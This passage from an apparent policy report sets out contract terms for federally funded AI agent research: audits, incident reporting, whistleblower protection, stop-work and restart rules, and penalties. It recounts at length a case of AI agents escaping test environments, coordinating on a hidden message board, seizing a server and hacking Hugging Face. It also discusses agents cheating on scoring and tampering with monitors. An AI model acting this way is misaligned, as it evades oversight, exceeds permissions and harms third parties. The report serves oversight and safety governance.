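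The accord's one advantage over a contract is that it applies to a company's frontier models whoever pays for them. An agency could therefore require the company to hand over its accord auditor's findings on any covered system within ten days. The company has already promised to have the audit done, so the term would add very little cost.

### What the company will object to

Trade secrets will probably be the hardest part of the negotiation. Training logs contain methods that competitors want, and an agent's written reasoning may reveal them too. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read the unredacted transcripts but publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. The agency can likewise let the company redact trade secrets from anything published, but not from what the agency or its auditor reads. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can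 be prosecuted, but the law generally doesn't cover private auditors in the same way, so they should sign a confidentiality agreement that makes them liable for leaks.

Each extra person with access makes a leak of the model weights more likely, as the company will also point out, but auditors can run the agents in a secure room on the company's computers without taking the weights anywhere. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols, and companies that do classified work already have to admit government security inspectors. The transcripts can stay on site as well. If the company sends the agency a hash of each day's logs, the agency can later detect any change to them without storing a copy that somebody might steal.

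The company may also object that an auditor isn't independent, fearing that it works for a competitor or wants to stop the research altogether. The agency worries instead that the auditor hopes to be hired by the company. The company and the agency should both see a list of the auditor's clients and funders, and the auditor's staff should agree not to work for the company or its direct competitors for a year after the audit. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The company could object to a particular auditor and give reasons, but the contracting officer should decide. However, few organizations can do this work, and several of them already have agreements with OpenAI. If OpenAI won the award, the agency might have to accept one of these organizations and ask it to assign different staff.

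### An audit budget

The company will bring up the cost, so an estimate is useful. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but used roughly $400,000 in free model credits. The estimate below assumes the same amount in credits for a serious incident and a quarter as much for each review before a gate. It values everyone's time at $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in the Chen study.

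| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly checks | One auditor for 160 hours a month over 24 months | $576,000 |
| Longer reviews | One before each of the three gates and one in reserve for an incident; two people for six weeks each time, including three on site | $288,000 |
| Running the models | $100,000 for each gate review and $400,000 for the reserve | $700,000 |
| Company staff | 288 hours per review: 12 interviews at four hours each with preparation, and two engineers for three weeks | $172,800 |
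| Storage | 60 terabytes at $20 per terabyte a month for eight years | $115,200 |
| **Total** | | **$1,852,000** |

The estimated cost is 3.9% of the award. The monthly auditor would also spend 50 hours a month reading the 100 ordinary experiments that the agency samples, at half an hour each. The estimate excludes the cost of the gate tests and of the financial audit, which the agency would need under any cost-reimbursement contract.

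The total cost depends mostly on the price of labor and computing. If everyone's time cost $300 an hour and all four reviews used $400,000 of computing, the total would be about $3.8 million, or 7.9% of the award. The company may argue that this money would be better spent on research, but the agency could save some of it by canceling the reserve review if no serious incident occurs. The agency shouldn't cut the storage budget, because six of the eight years of storage come after the final payment, when the company can no longer bill for keeping the records.

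## Requiring incident reports and protecting the people who make them

If some of the agents in the example award escape their test environment on a Saturday, the audit plan's monthly checks and sampled experiments are unlikely to catch it that weekend, so the agency will have to rely on the company to report it.

### The Pentagon's 72-hour clause

The best-tested reporting clause in US contracts is clause 252.204-7012 of DFARS, the defense supplement to the FAR. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires contractors to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. A cyber incident is an action taken through a computer network that compromises an information system or the information on it, or that could harm either. The duty applies when the incident affects either an unclassified system that handles covered defense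 information, such as controlled technical data, or support that the contract designates as operationally critical.

The contractor must look for signs of compromise on the affected machines and on any others that the intruder may have reached. It must keep images of the affected systems, along with the relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report. If the Pentagon asks, the contractor must provide any further information or equipment needed for a forensic analysis. Subcontractors that handle covered information have the same duties. They report directly to the Pentagon and give the prime contractor the report's number.

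The right to obtain evidence after an incident may be the most useful part of the clause to copy. In August 2026, a member of Congress asked OpenAI for logs of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained on September 2 that the company had replied without releasing them. With this clause, a contracting officer could have insisted on getting the logs. The example award's audit clause already requires the funded company to keep transcripts for years, so the incident clause mainly needs to add machine images and network records.

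The Pentagon's clause has survived the rewrite of the procurement rules, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. Its effectiveness is harder to judge. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimates 16,223 responses a year from 1,971 firms, but the figure combines incident reports with routine paperwork such as statements about cloud computing.

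GSA's AI clause has the same 72-hour deadline, but the trigger is a material violation of the clause itself, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A company that sends this notice is admitting a breach, so its lawyers have a reason to argue that the violation wasn't material. If agents did something alarming without violating the clause, the company wouldn't have to report it.

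### What should count as an incident

The Pentagon's definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it could cover an agent that broke into the company's servers. But a research cluster that held only the company's code and public benchmarks wouldn't be a covered system. The clause also wouldn't apply if an engineer with valid access started an unapproved training run, or if an agent cheated on a test without exceeding its permissions.

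Another defense clause, DFARS 252.228-7005, is closer to what a funder of AI research needs. The same Federal Register notice describes it as requiring contractors to report promptly all pertinent facts about any accident involving an aircraft, missile or space launch vehicle that they are building or repairing. Nobody has to decide whether there was a security breach. A similar clause for the example award could read:

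> A reportable incident is any of the following events, whether or not it causes harm, that occurs while the company is researching, testing or internally using a covered system:
>
> (a) An AI system acts outside the computers, accounts or permissions that the company approved for its task.
>
> (b) An AI system interferes with its test, score, monitor or records, or contacts agents that the company meant to isolate it from.
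>
> (c) A person or an AI system trains or copies a covered system without the required approval.
>
> (d) The company loses records that this contract requires, or finds that it can no longer trust them.
>
> (e) An AI system attempts any of these actions and fails, or the company finds a gap that would have allowed one (a near miss).
>
> The reporting period starts when an employee first suspects an incident, or when an hour has passed since an automated alert and no person has ruled it out.

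The opening words of the incident clause are deliberately broader than the definition of covered research, because a routine hacking test might involve no planned change to the agents and so could fall outside the scope clause. The incident clause excludes ordinary use by the company's customers, because a popular model could otherwise lead to thousands of reports a day.

The last sentence is there because the Pentagon's clause doesn't define "discovery", so a company could decide that it hadn't discovered anything until its investigation was over. The one-hour limit is demanding but realistic. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If the people who receive an urgent alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

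The company shouldn't have to phone the agency about every incident. Even the best current models would probably cheat about once a week in this research, and most of these cases would be minor. The deadlines should depend on how quickly someone might need to act:

| Deadline | Events | What the company sends | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | An agent reaches the internet or another outside system without permission, gains administrator rights, or copies a model out of its approved environment | A call and a short message on what happened, what is still running and what evidence the company has saved | The contracting officer, the agency's technical officer on call, and anyone whose systems may be affected |
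| 72 hours | All of the above, plus successful interference with tests or records, unapproved training or copying, and lost logs | A written report with a timeline, the versions involved and the steps taken so far | The contracting officer, the agency's technical staff and the outside evaluator |
| 30 days | Every event that required a 4-hour notice, and any other that the agency selects | An analysis of the cause, the company's response and whether the fix works | The same people and the government's AI center, which can warn other agencies |
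| Monthly | Near misses and ordinary cheating | A log with one line for each event | The agency's technical staff and the auditor |

The 30-day analysis should explain why the agents acted as they did and which control failed. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. In the example award, the outside evaluator would review the analysis and send any disagreement directly to the agency.

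### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone in isolated environments, with some safeguards turned off so the test would show their full ability. Most of the damage came from agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, while GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less.

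Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their secret message board. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part.

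The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal server that was meant only to supply them with software. By May 26, some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both activities around that time. In late June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights on the server. A security tool raised an alert on June 27 and responders traced it to the test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

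The server failed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. The leaders of the incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and within a day agents were on the internet again, with a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

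Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also emphasizes that OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, after agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off another alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

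The two published accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't stop agents that were studying the scorer. OpenAI also excluded its own response and the earlier incidents in training from the Wijk investigation. A contract should let the evaluator examine both, since failing to act on early warnings was a large part of what went wrong.

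### The timeline under the draft clause

Suppose that the draft clause had applied to these models. OpenAI would have owed four sets of reports, with the first due more than six weeks before the break-in:

| Date | What staff saw | Who would have reported | Notice due | Written report due | Analysis due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The internal team that noticed | Same day | May 29 | June 25 |
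| June 27 | Suspicious network activity from the hacking test | The responders on call | Same day | June 30 | July 27 |
| July 5 | Agents in control of the software server | The incident responders | Same day | July 8 | August 4 |
| July 19 | Signs of an attack on OpenAI's own systems | The incident responders | Same day | July 22 | August 18 |

The May analysis would have been due the day before agents first gained administrator rights. By July 5, the agency would have had two warnings about the message board, so it might have asked why testing was about to resume. But the agency could have made the same mistake as OpenAI's staff, who knew the system much better. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

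The Pentagon's clause might have required OpenAI to send the Pentagon a report by July 8, but only if the server handled covered defense information.

No reporting clause would have produced a notice during the break-in, because OpenAI hadn't detected it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The quality of the reports depends on the monitoring, so the agency should test the monitor as well as the agents.

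On Sunday, July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. If a contract had allowed one hour to rule out the alert and four more to send notice, the agency would have heard by 17:03. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 also came on weekends. The agency needs a technical officer on call who can understand the message, because a notice sent to a contracting officer's office inbox won't be much use.

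The person who sees the problem should also be able to file the notice without a manager's approval. In June and July, OpenAI had the information, but it didn't reach the people who could have put it together. If a notice is mistaken, the company can easily correct it later.

### Finding the incidents that nobody reports

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it hadn't disclosed earlier cases, after researchers suggested that the company had known by June about agents hijacking a German website. Some incidents became known because outsiders found them. According to an earlier letter from Representative Casar's office, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed two unsanctioned actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the evaluator Irregular identified a separate incident. The contract should therefore require outside evaluators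 to send their own reports to the agency, so that the company can't decide which of their findings to pass on.

The agency can also use the experiments it reads to estimate how much the company leaves out. Suppose its readers find 12 reportable events in the 600 experiments they check over six months, and nine were already in the company's log. The estimated reporting rate is 75%, although with so few events the 95% interval runs from 43% to 95%. If only three of the 12 were in the log, the interval would be about 5% to 57%, and the company would need to explain why so many were missing. The readers should choose each month's sample after the company submits its log, so that the company can't report only the events they are about to see.

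This check works for common problems such as interference with scoring, but it would rarely catch a serious one-time break-in. For such break-ins, the agency could run an unannounced drill in which one senior person at the company knows the alert is staged and everyone else has to meet the four-hour deadline.

In any month with no incidents, a company should also have to send a statement saying so, signed by a named manager. A log may be empty because nothing happened or because nobody looked, and having to sign gives the manager a reason to find out which. Some contractors have already paid settlements to the government over false statements about cybersecurity.

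### Protection for prompt reports

If every report counted against the company, it would report as little as possible. The Pentagon addresses this in DFARS *Subpart 204.73*, the policy that accompanies its cyber clause. Under that policy, a reported incident isn't by itself evidence that the contractor failed to provide adequate security, but the contracting officer can still consider it in a wider assessment of compliance.

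The example award should go slightly further and bar the agency from cutting the company's fee or lowering its performance rating solely because of an incident report that was accurate and on time. This protection shouldn't cover a deliberate violation, a late or misleading report, or a repeat of an incident whose cause the company had promised to fix. It also shouldn't prevent the agency from halting dangerous work, because a halt is a safety measure even if the company sees it as a punishment.

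The decision gates already fit this approach fairly well. The month 18 limit of six cheats applies to the 600 experiments that the agency selects, not to the incidents in the company's log, so reporting more incidents wouldn't hurt the company's chances of passing. The agency should keep it that way, because the company would probably report far fewer incidents if they counted toward the limit.

### Protection for employees

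An employee may know about an incident that managers have decided not to report. Two federal laws protect contractor staff who come forward: 10 U.S.C. 4701 for Pentagon and NASA awards, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 for awards from most other agencies. The rewrite of the FAR didn't repeal either law, and the Department of Commerce (2025) lists section 4712 among the laws its revised rules are based on.

Under these laws, an employer may not fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of a problem such as gross mismanagement of the contract, a violation of a law related to it, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who is punished for a disclosure has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. The agency can order the company to reinstate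 the employee with back pay. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue in federal court. Employers can't make employees sign these rights away.

An AI researcher's worry that the next version of the agents might be harder to control could be too vague to count as a "specific" danger under these laws. The laws also protect disclosures only to members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the agency's contract overseers, law enforcement, courts, and people at the company whose job is to deal with misconduct. Private evaluators such as METR aren't on the list, so the engineer who knows most about an incident may speak to an evaluator every day without protection under either law.

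OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 shows why such protection could matter. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons each gave publicly. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it.

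Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers said in a joint letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

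OpenAI disputes this. It told Chan's news agency and the public that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting auditors' access. Even if OpenAI does neither, the firings could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, whatever the real reason for the firings was, and evaluators may never find out what employees left out.

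A funding contract could reduce that uncertainty with a term like this:

> The company may not punish anyone for reporting an incident to the agency, or for giving the outside evaluator information that the audit clause entitles the evaluator to see. Each side must name its contacts. The company must give the contracting officer written reasons at least five working days before it dismisses or reassigns a named contact. If the person poses an immediate security risk, the company may suspend their access at once and send its reasons within one working day.

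Under this term, OpenAI would have had to put its reasons for dismissing Korbak in writing. The dismissal would have breached the contract if those reasons concerned information that METR was entitled to see, but not if Korbak had shared something else. The term wouldn't protect someone who misused access to an executive's email or leaked to the press, and it would cover Balesni's exchanges with other companies only if the contract named them as permitted recipients.

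Employees aren't parties to the award and usually couldn't enforce this promise in court, so the company should repeat it in its employment agreements, where they can rely on it directly. The agency should also include the promise in any other transaction agreement, because the two whistleblower laws refer to contracts and grants, and an employee might have to argue that they apply.

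## Writing stop-work and restart terms

The AI agents may still be running when the agency receives a four-hour notice that something has gone wrong. The contract must give the agency the right to stop them and specify who pays for the stoppage and when work can restart.

### The standard stop-work order

The usual clause for this is FAR's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989). It is optional, but DARPA's model research contract, *Award/Contract*, already includes it. A stoppage under the clause goes like this:

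1. The contracting officer sends the company a written order to stop all or part of the work. The order has to cite the clause.
2. The company complies immediately and takes all reasonable steps to limit the cost of the stopped work.
3. Within 90 days, the contracting officer either cancels the order or terminates the work it covers. A longer stoppage needs the company's agreement.
4. If the stoppage delayed the company or raised its costs, the contracting officer adjusts the contract to make up for it. The company has 30 days after the stoppage to ask, although the contracting officer can accept a later claim until the final payment.

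The example award would use Alternate I, the version of the stop-work clause for cost-reimbursement contracts. It lets the contracting officer adjust the estimated cost, the fee, the schedule and any other term that the stoppage affects.

The clause has two weaknesses for this kind of research. If the contracting officer does nothing for 90 days, the order expires and the company "shall resume work", so dangerous agents could start running again because an official missed a date. The clause also has no exception for a company that caused the stoppage itself. The equivalent clause for fixed-price construction, in the Department of Energy's copy of the overhauled rules, allows no adjustment for a delay that the contractor's own fault or negligence would have caused anyway. The example contract should include that sentence. The company would still recover its costs if the agents misbehaved and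 nobody had been negligent, which seems fair.

An agency must also follow the procedure in FAR's *42.1303 Stop-work orders*. An official above the contracting officer must approve the order, and the agency should generally issue one only if it can't feasibly agree on a suspension with the company. The section's examples of reasons to stop work include advances in the state of the art, engineering breakthroughs and program changes, but not danger. Although other reasons are possible, the contract should name safety as one so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency.

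The FAR overhaul changes little in these rules, moving the procedure to section 42.1003 and keeping the clause's wording. Pentagon contracting officers have used the new text since March 16, 2026, under DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026). The formal proposal for this part of the FAR hasn't appeared yet, so the wording could still change. The clause number might also change, with its prefix going from 52.2 to 52.4, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

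### Terminating the work

If the agency decides not to restart, it can terminate for convenience, which means ending all or part of the contract because doing so is in the government's interest. Unlike a termination for default, this doesn't require the agency to show a breach. The company must stop work, end the related subcontracts and, if the contracting officer directs, hand over unfinished work that it would have had to deliver. The example contract lists the agents as a deliverable, so the agency could demand the latest version. If the contract had asked only for a final report, the agency might get only an unfinished draft.

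The FAR Council's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul Parts 3 and 49* (June 2026) proposed giving a company 90 days instead of a year after termination to submit its settlement proposal, and 60 days instead of 120 to list the leftover property. If the agency stopped the example award and terminated it 90 days later, the company's proposal would be due within 180 days of the stop instead of 455. Large settlement proposals would no longer trigger an automatic audit. The official handling the settlement would instead decide based on risk, and should probably request an audit here because the company splits its computing bill between public and private work.

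Termination is hard to undo because, under the proposed text, the agency can reinstate terminated work only if the company consents in writing and the government still needs it. An agency that isn't sure how serious an incident was should begin with a stop-work order, since the company has to resume work when the order ends.

### Grants and other transactions

The rules for grants, in 2 CFR 200.339 to 200.343, give an agency less freedom to stop work but make stopping cheaper:

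| | FAR contract | Grant | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a suspension | The agency needs time to decide what to do | The recipient broke a rule or term, and extra conditions can't fix the problem | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Length | Up to 90 days, or longer if the company agrees | No fixed limit | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Costs during the suspension | Reasonable costs, through an adjustment | Mainly commitments that the recipient properly made beforehand, unless the agency authorizes more | Whatever the agreement allows |
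| Grounds for ending the work | The government's interest, or default | Noncompliance, mutual consent or a ground stated in the award | Whatever the agreement allows |

An agency can suspend a grant for noncompliance, so it might have no grounds to do so if AI agents broke out of their test environment even though the university had followed every rule. The award should require the university to stop work after certain events, whether or not anyone is at fault. The university can also end the grant by giving written notice, and the agency would then lose much of its influence over the research. If the agency penalizes the university for noncompliance, the university has a right to object. These rules may change, because an August 2025 executive order directed OMB to revise them so that discretionary grants allow termination for convenience.

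If the agency copies the FAR stop-work clause into an other transaction agreement, it also needs to add a termination clause, because the stop-work clause relies on one. National laboratory contracts may already contain both. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work Order*, for example, uses the FAR clause.

### Why an order may come too late

A stop-work order suits a project staffed by people. If the agency notices a problem on Friday evening and the company's staff get the order on Monday morning, they will probably have done little or no work in between. But 125 AI agents running continuously would have worked 63 hours each, or nearly 7,900 hours in total, about four years of full-time work for one person.

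The agency can save some time by having the senior official approve certain orders in advance, so that the contracting officer can send one by email at night. The agency still can't act until it hears about the problem, and in the example award, the company might have five hours after an automated alert to send its notice.

The company should therefore have a standing duty to halt first and notify afterwards, because its own staff can act soonest. There is a precedent: in 2004, the director of Los Alamos halted nearly all of the laboratory's work without waiting for an order from Washington. The contract must also cover the company's costs. The standard clause covers only stoppages that the contracting officer ordered, so a company that halted on its own initiative might get neither the money nor extra time to finish the work.

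### Automatic stops

A duty to halt works best when the contract specifies which events trigger it. If someone has to decide each time, they will be under pressure to keep going. A contracting officer who stops the work has to persuade a superior, find money for the idle staff and computers, and explain the delay to a program office that wants results. The company's engineers are also under pressure from deadlines. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue on June 27. A rule that halted any agent with unauthorized administrator rights would probably have stopped the test that day.

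But automatic stops can waste a lot of time on false alarms. Suppose the weekly cheating test halted all work for a week whenever three or more of its 100 runs involved cheating. Agents with a true cheating rate of 0.8% would trigger this about 5% of the time, or roughly five times in 24 months. If 35% of the company's costs continued during these stops, the agency would pay about $800,000 in total for idle capacity, and the project would lose five weeks. It is better for a bad weekly result to trigger only the full test, as in the evaluation terms.

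Automatic stops also give the company an incentive to overlook problems. If every alert halted the agents, engineers might make the monitor less sensitive, which is another reason for the agency to test it and approve any changes. A halt should be short and fully paid unless the company was negligent, so that staff don't hesitate to trigger one.

The example award could combine automatic stops with the ordinary order:

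| Event | What stops | How long | Who can end the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any event that requires a four-hour notice | The version involved and its copies | 72 hours, unless the agency orders more | Two named managers if they document a false alarm; otherwise the contracting officer |
| The monitor or the logs fail | All agents that depend on them | Until they work again | The company, which records the stop |
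| A version fails the full cheating test | That version; the last accepted version can continue | Until it passes the retest or the agency accepts a replacement | The contracting officer |
| Anything else that worries the agency | Whatever the stop-work order covers | Up to 90 days | The contracting officer, with a superior's approval |

The person who decides whether an event belongs in the top row will still face pressure. But if two managers wrongly call something a false alarm, the auditor can find their names on the record.

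### What counts as a halt

"Stop work" is a clear instruction to an engineer, but it leaves a lot open when the work consists of thousands of computing jobs. Software that manages large computing clusters often restarts jobs when they fail, so ending the agents one at a time may achieve nothing. Agents may also have scheduled jobs for later, or be running on a cloud account that the incident team doesn't know about. The contract could define a halt like this:

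> (a) For each affected system, the company must cut off network access and credentials, save the state of every running job, and then end it. (b) It must cancel scheduled and queued jobs, turn off automatic restarts, and block any of the system's code changes that people have not yet approved. (c) It must do the same for every copy, including copies held by subcontractors and cloud providers, and must tell outside model suppliers to disable the system's access. (d) It must keep all saved versions and logs, which only named investigators may open or run. (e) An affected system is the version involved in the event and any copy or later version of it, except one that only serves customers.

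The order of the steps in paragraph (a) matters. Ending a job immediately could destroy evidence, and saving its state while it is still online would give an agent more time to act. The company can save the evidence more safely once the job is offline.

Finding the copies will be harder than ending the jobs. A search for the version's hash would find identical copies, but not copies that somebody had trained further. The company would also need to check its register of internal use, but an agent might have made a copy that isn't listed there. Billing records from the cloud providers could reveal jobs that should have stopped.

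Paragraph (d) prevents the company from deleting a dangerous model in a panic. Investigators can't find out what went wrong from transcripts alone, and may need to run the model in isolation.

Paragraph (e) does not cover versions that only serve customers, because shutting down a commercial product could cost more than the entire award. This leaves a gap if the product has the same flaw. But a customer's chatbot usually has fewer permissions than a research agent, and an agency would need much stronger legal powers to shut down products than a research contract provides.

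The controls that carry out the halt must be kept where the agents can't change them. A stop button on the software server that OpenAI's agents took over might not have worked. The contractor should also practice the halt. It could stop all the agents without warning before the month 6 gate and report how long it took for the last job to end.

### What a stop would cost

A 90-day stop in the example award would cover $6 million of planned work. If 35% of that is fixed cost, such as reserved computers and staff whom the company keeps on, the government would pay about $2.1 million for idle capacity:

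$$\$2\text{ million} \times 3 \text{ months} \times 0.35 = \$2.1\text{ million}$$

The other $3.9 million would still be available for later research. The agency would need to raise the award to $50.1 million to complete everything it had planned. Otherwise, it would get about 4% less research. The company might also ask for a higher fee.

The fixed share depends mostly on how the company gets its computing. Suppose that $1.2 million of the monthly $2 million pays for computing and that $300,000 of the remaining costs would continue during a stop. If the company rented all its chips by the hour, the fixed share would be 15%. It would be 35% if the company had reserved a third of its computing in advance, and 75% if it had reserved everything and couldn't resell any of it.

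| Length of stop | Planned work | 15% fixed | 35% fixed | 75% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $200,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| 14 days | $933,000 | $140,000 | $327,000 | $700,000 |
| 30 days | $2 million | $300,000 | $700,000 | $1.5 million |
| 90 days | $6 million | $900,000 | $2.1 million | $4.5 million |

Computing time that the company can cancel or resell might therefore be worth a higher hourly price. The agency should also set aside about $2 million at the start, because a contracting officer who has to find the money during an incident may judge the incident less serious than it is.

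Short halts cost little compared with the damage they might prevent. Even if only one alarm in 20 is real, a three-day halt that costs $70,000 is worthwhile when it prevents more than $1.4 million of damage in the real case. An unplanned 90-day stop is much harder to justify unless the agency has good evidence of danger. The contracting officer should therefore have to decide after the first 72 hours whether to issue a formal order, rather than just let the halt continue.

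### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 without fully understanding what its agents had done. To prevent a similar mistake, the example contract should say in advance what evidence the agency needs before a restart:

> The contracting officer will approve a restart after the company has (a) explained what the system did and which controls failed; (b) accounted for every copy of the system; (c) recreated the conditions of the event and shown the outside evaluator that the fix works; and (d) passed the full cheating test with the version it wants to run. The contracting officer must decide within ten working days of receiving this evidence. In the first week after a restart, the company may run at most a tenth of its usual number of experiments, without internet access, and a person must read every transcript.

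Paragraph (a) would probably have delayed the July 7 restart. Paragraph (c) gives some protection if the explanation is wrong, since the company has to show that the fix works under realistic conditions. Reading every transcript in the first week wouldn't be much of a burden. At 500 experiments a month, a tenth of a normal week's volume is about 12 experiments, which would take about six hours to read.

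Sometimes nobody will be able to explain why the agents acted as they did. The company could then go back to an older version, but that version would also have to pass the test. OpenAI's agents had started leaving each other messages in May, so going back in July to a version from a few weeks earlier might have restored a model with the same behavior.

The restart conditions must also still apply after a stop-work order ends. FAR lets an agency shorten the 90-day period but doesn't mention lengthening it, so the agency shouldn't rely on writing "180 days" into the clause. Instead, it can specify in the work statement that a halt cancels its acceptance of the affected version, and that only accepted versions may do covered research. When the order expires, the company must resume work, but it can't use that version until it meets the restart conditions.

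The company needs protection in case the agency never decides. If the contracting officer misses the ten-day deadline, the company should be able to work with the last accepted version, provided that version wasn't involved in the event. If no such version exists, the agency should pay all the idle costs and a matching share of the fee until it decides.

### If the company continues with its own money

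The main objection to these terms is that a stop-work order covers only "the work called for by this contract". If the company spends $8 million a month of its own money on the same research and the agency spends $2 million, a stop-work order leaves 80% of the spending in place. The 2014 US pause on funding for certain virus experiments had a similar limit, because privately funded researchers could choose whether to join it.

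The duty to limit costs makes the problem worse. The company can limit them most easily by moving its engineers and chips to other projects, most obviously the privately funded half of the same codebase. The agency would save money, but the research would barely slow down. After 90 days, the company could return with agents three months more advanced than those the agency had stopped. It might also bill the agency for chips it claimed were idle but had used for private work, although an auditor could catch this by comparing the bills with the computing logs.

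One reply is to have the halt cover all work on the system, whoever funds it. This would be an exception to the scope clause's lighter duties for research that the company funds alone. A 72-hour halt would interrupt about $800,000 of private work, with an idle cost of $280,000 at the same 35%. The agency could pay that, and the company might accept such a halt for serious incidents. A 90-day halt would interrupt $24 million of private work, with an idle cost of $8.4 million. Few companies would accept a halt that long for a $48 million award, and few agencies could pay the idle cost.

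For longer stops, the agency can control which results of the company's private research enter a funded system, because the scope clause already requires them to go through the agency's tests first. The company should also have to say whether it is continuing the research privately, keep sending incident reports, and keep the halted version out of its private work until that version meets the restart conditions. This last duty is much narrower than a ban on the research, since the company could use other versions. The company might still refuse it, or accept it and later decide that breaking it was worth losing the award.

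The agency can also decline to order the next six months of work. This would matter a lot to a start-up that depended on the $12 million, but much less to a company already spending $48 million of its own over the same period. A university laboratory with no other source of money would usually have to stop. To stop a large AI company that is determined to continue, the government would need a law that covers private research.

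## Attaching penalties to a breach

A stop-work order halts the agents but doesn't punish the company, which usually recovers its costs. The agency needs a remedy that does punish the company if it hides an incident or runs untested agents. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum, such as $1 million for each hidden incident, if it is meant as punishment and isn't a reasonable forecast of the government's loss. The agency therefore depends mostly on remedies that federal law already provides.

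### The remedies in order of severity

| Remedy | Who starts it | What they must show | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a deliverable | The contracting officer | The work fails the contract's standard | Days to weeks |
| Withholding payment | The contracting officer | A required item is missing, or the contract doesn't allow a cost | Until the next monthly invoice |
| Reducing the fee | An official named in the contract | The company did poorly under the contract's fee plan | Until the end of the rating period, often 6 or 12 months |
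| Declining an option | The contracting officer | Nothing, though the company can allege bad faith | Until the next decision gate |
| Termination for default | The contracting officer | The company defaulted and didn't fix the problem within 10 days of a notice | Weeks, and possibly years of appeals |
| Suspension from new awards | The agency's suspending and debarring official | Adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need to act | Days to weeks |
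| Debarment | The same official | Serious misconduct, more likely than not | Several months |
| False Claims Act suit | The Justice Department or a private person | A knowing and material falsehood, more likely than not | Two to four years |

Withholding a fixed fee gives the agency limited leverage. Suppose that $3 million of the $48 million is the company's fee and the rest is cost. Under the standard fixed-fee clause, the contracting officer can withhold only $100,000 of the fee. An award fee, which the company earns only if the agency rates its work well, would be better, and the Department of Energy has cut such fees at its nuclear laboratories. The agency could make $1.5 million of the fee depend on whether it accepts the final agents. It could also cut the fee for late or missing incident reports, but not for incidents that the company reports promptly.

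Termination for default is also a weaker penalty than its name suggests. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the company still recovers its allowable costs. It loses part of its fee, but the government can't charge it the extra cost of hiring a replacement. The lasting harm is to the company's reputation, because the default goes into a federal database that contracting officers check before making new awards.

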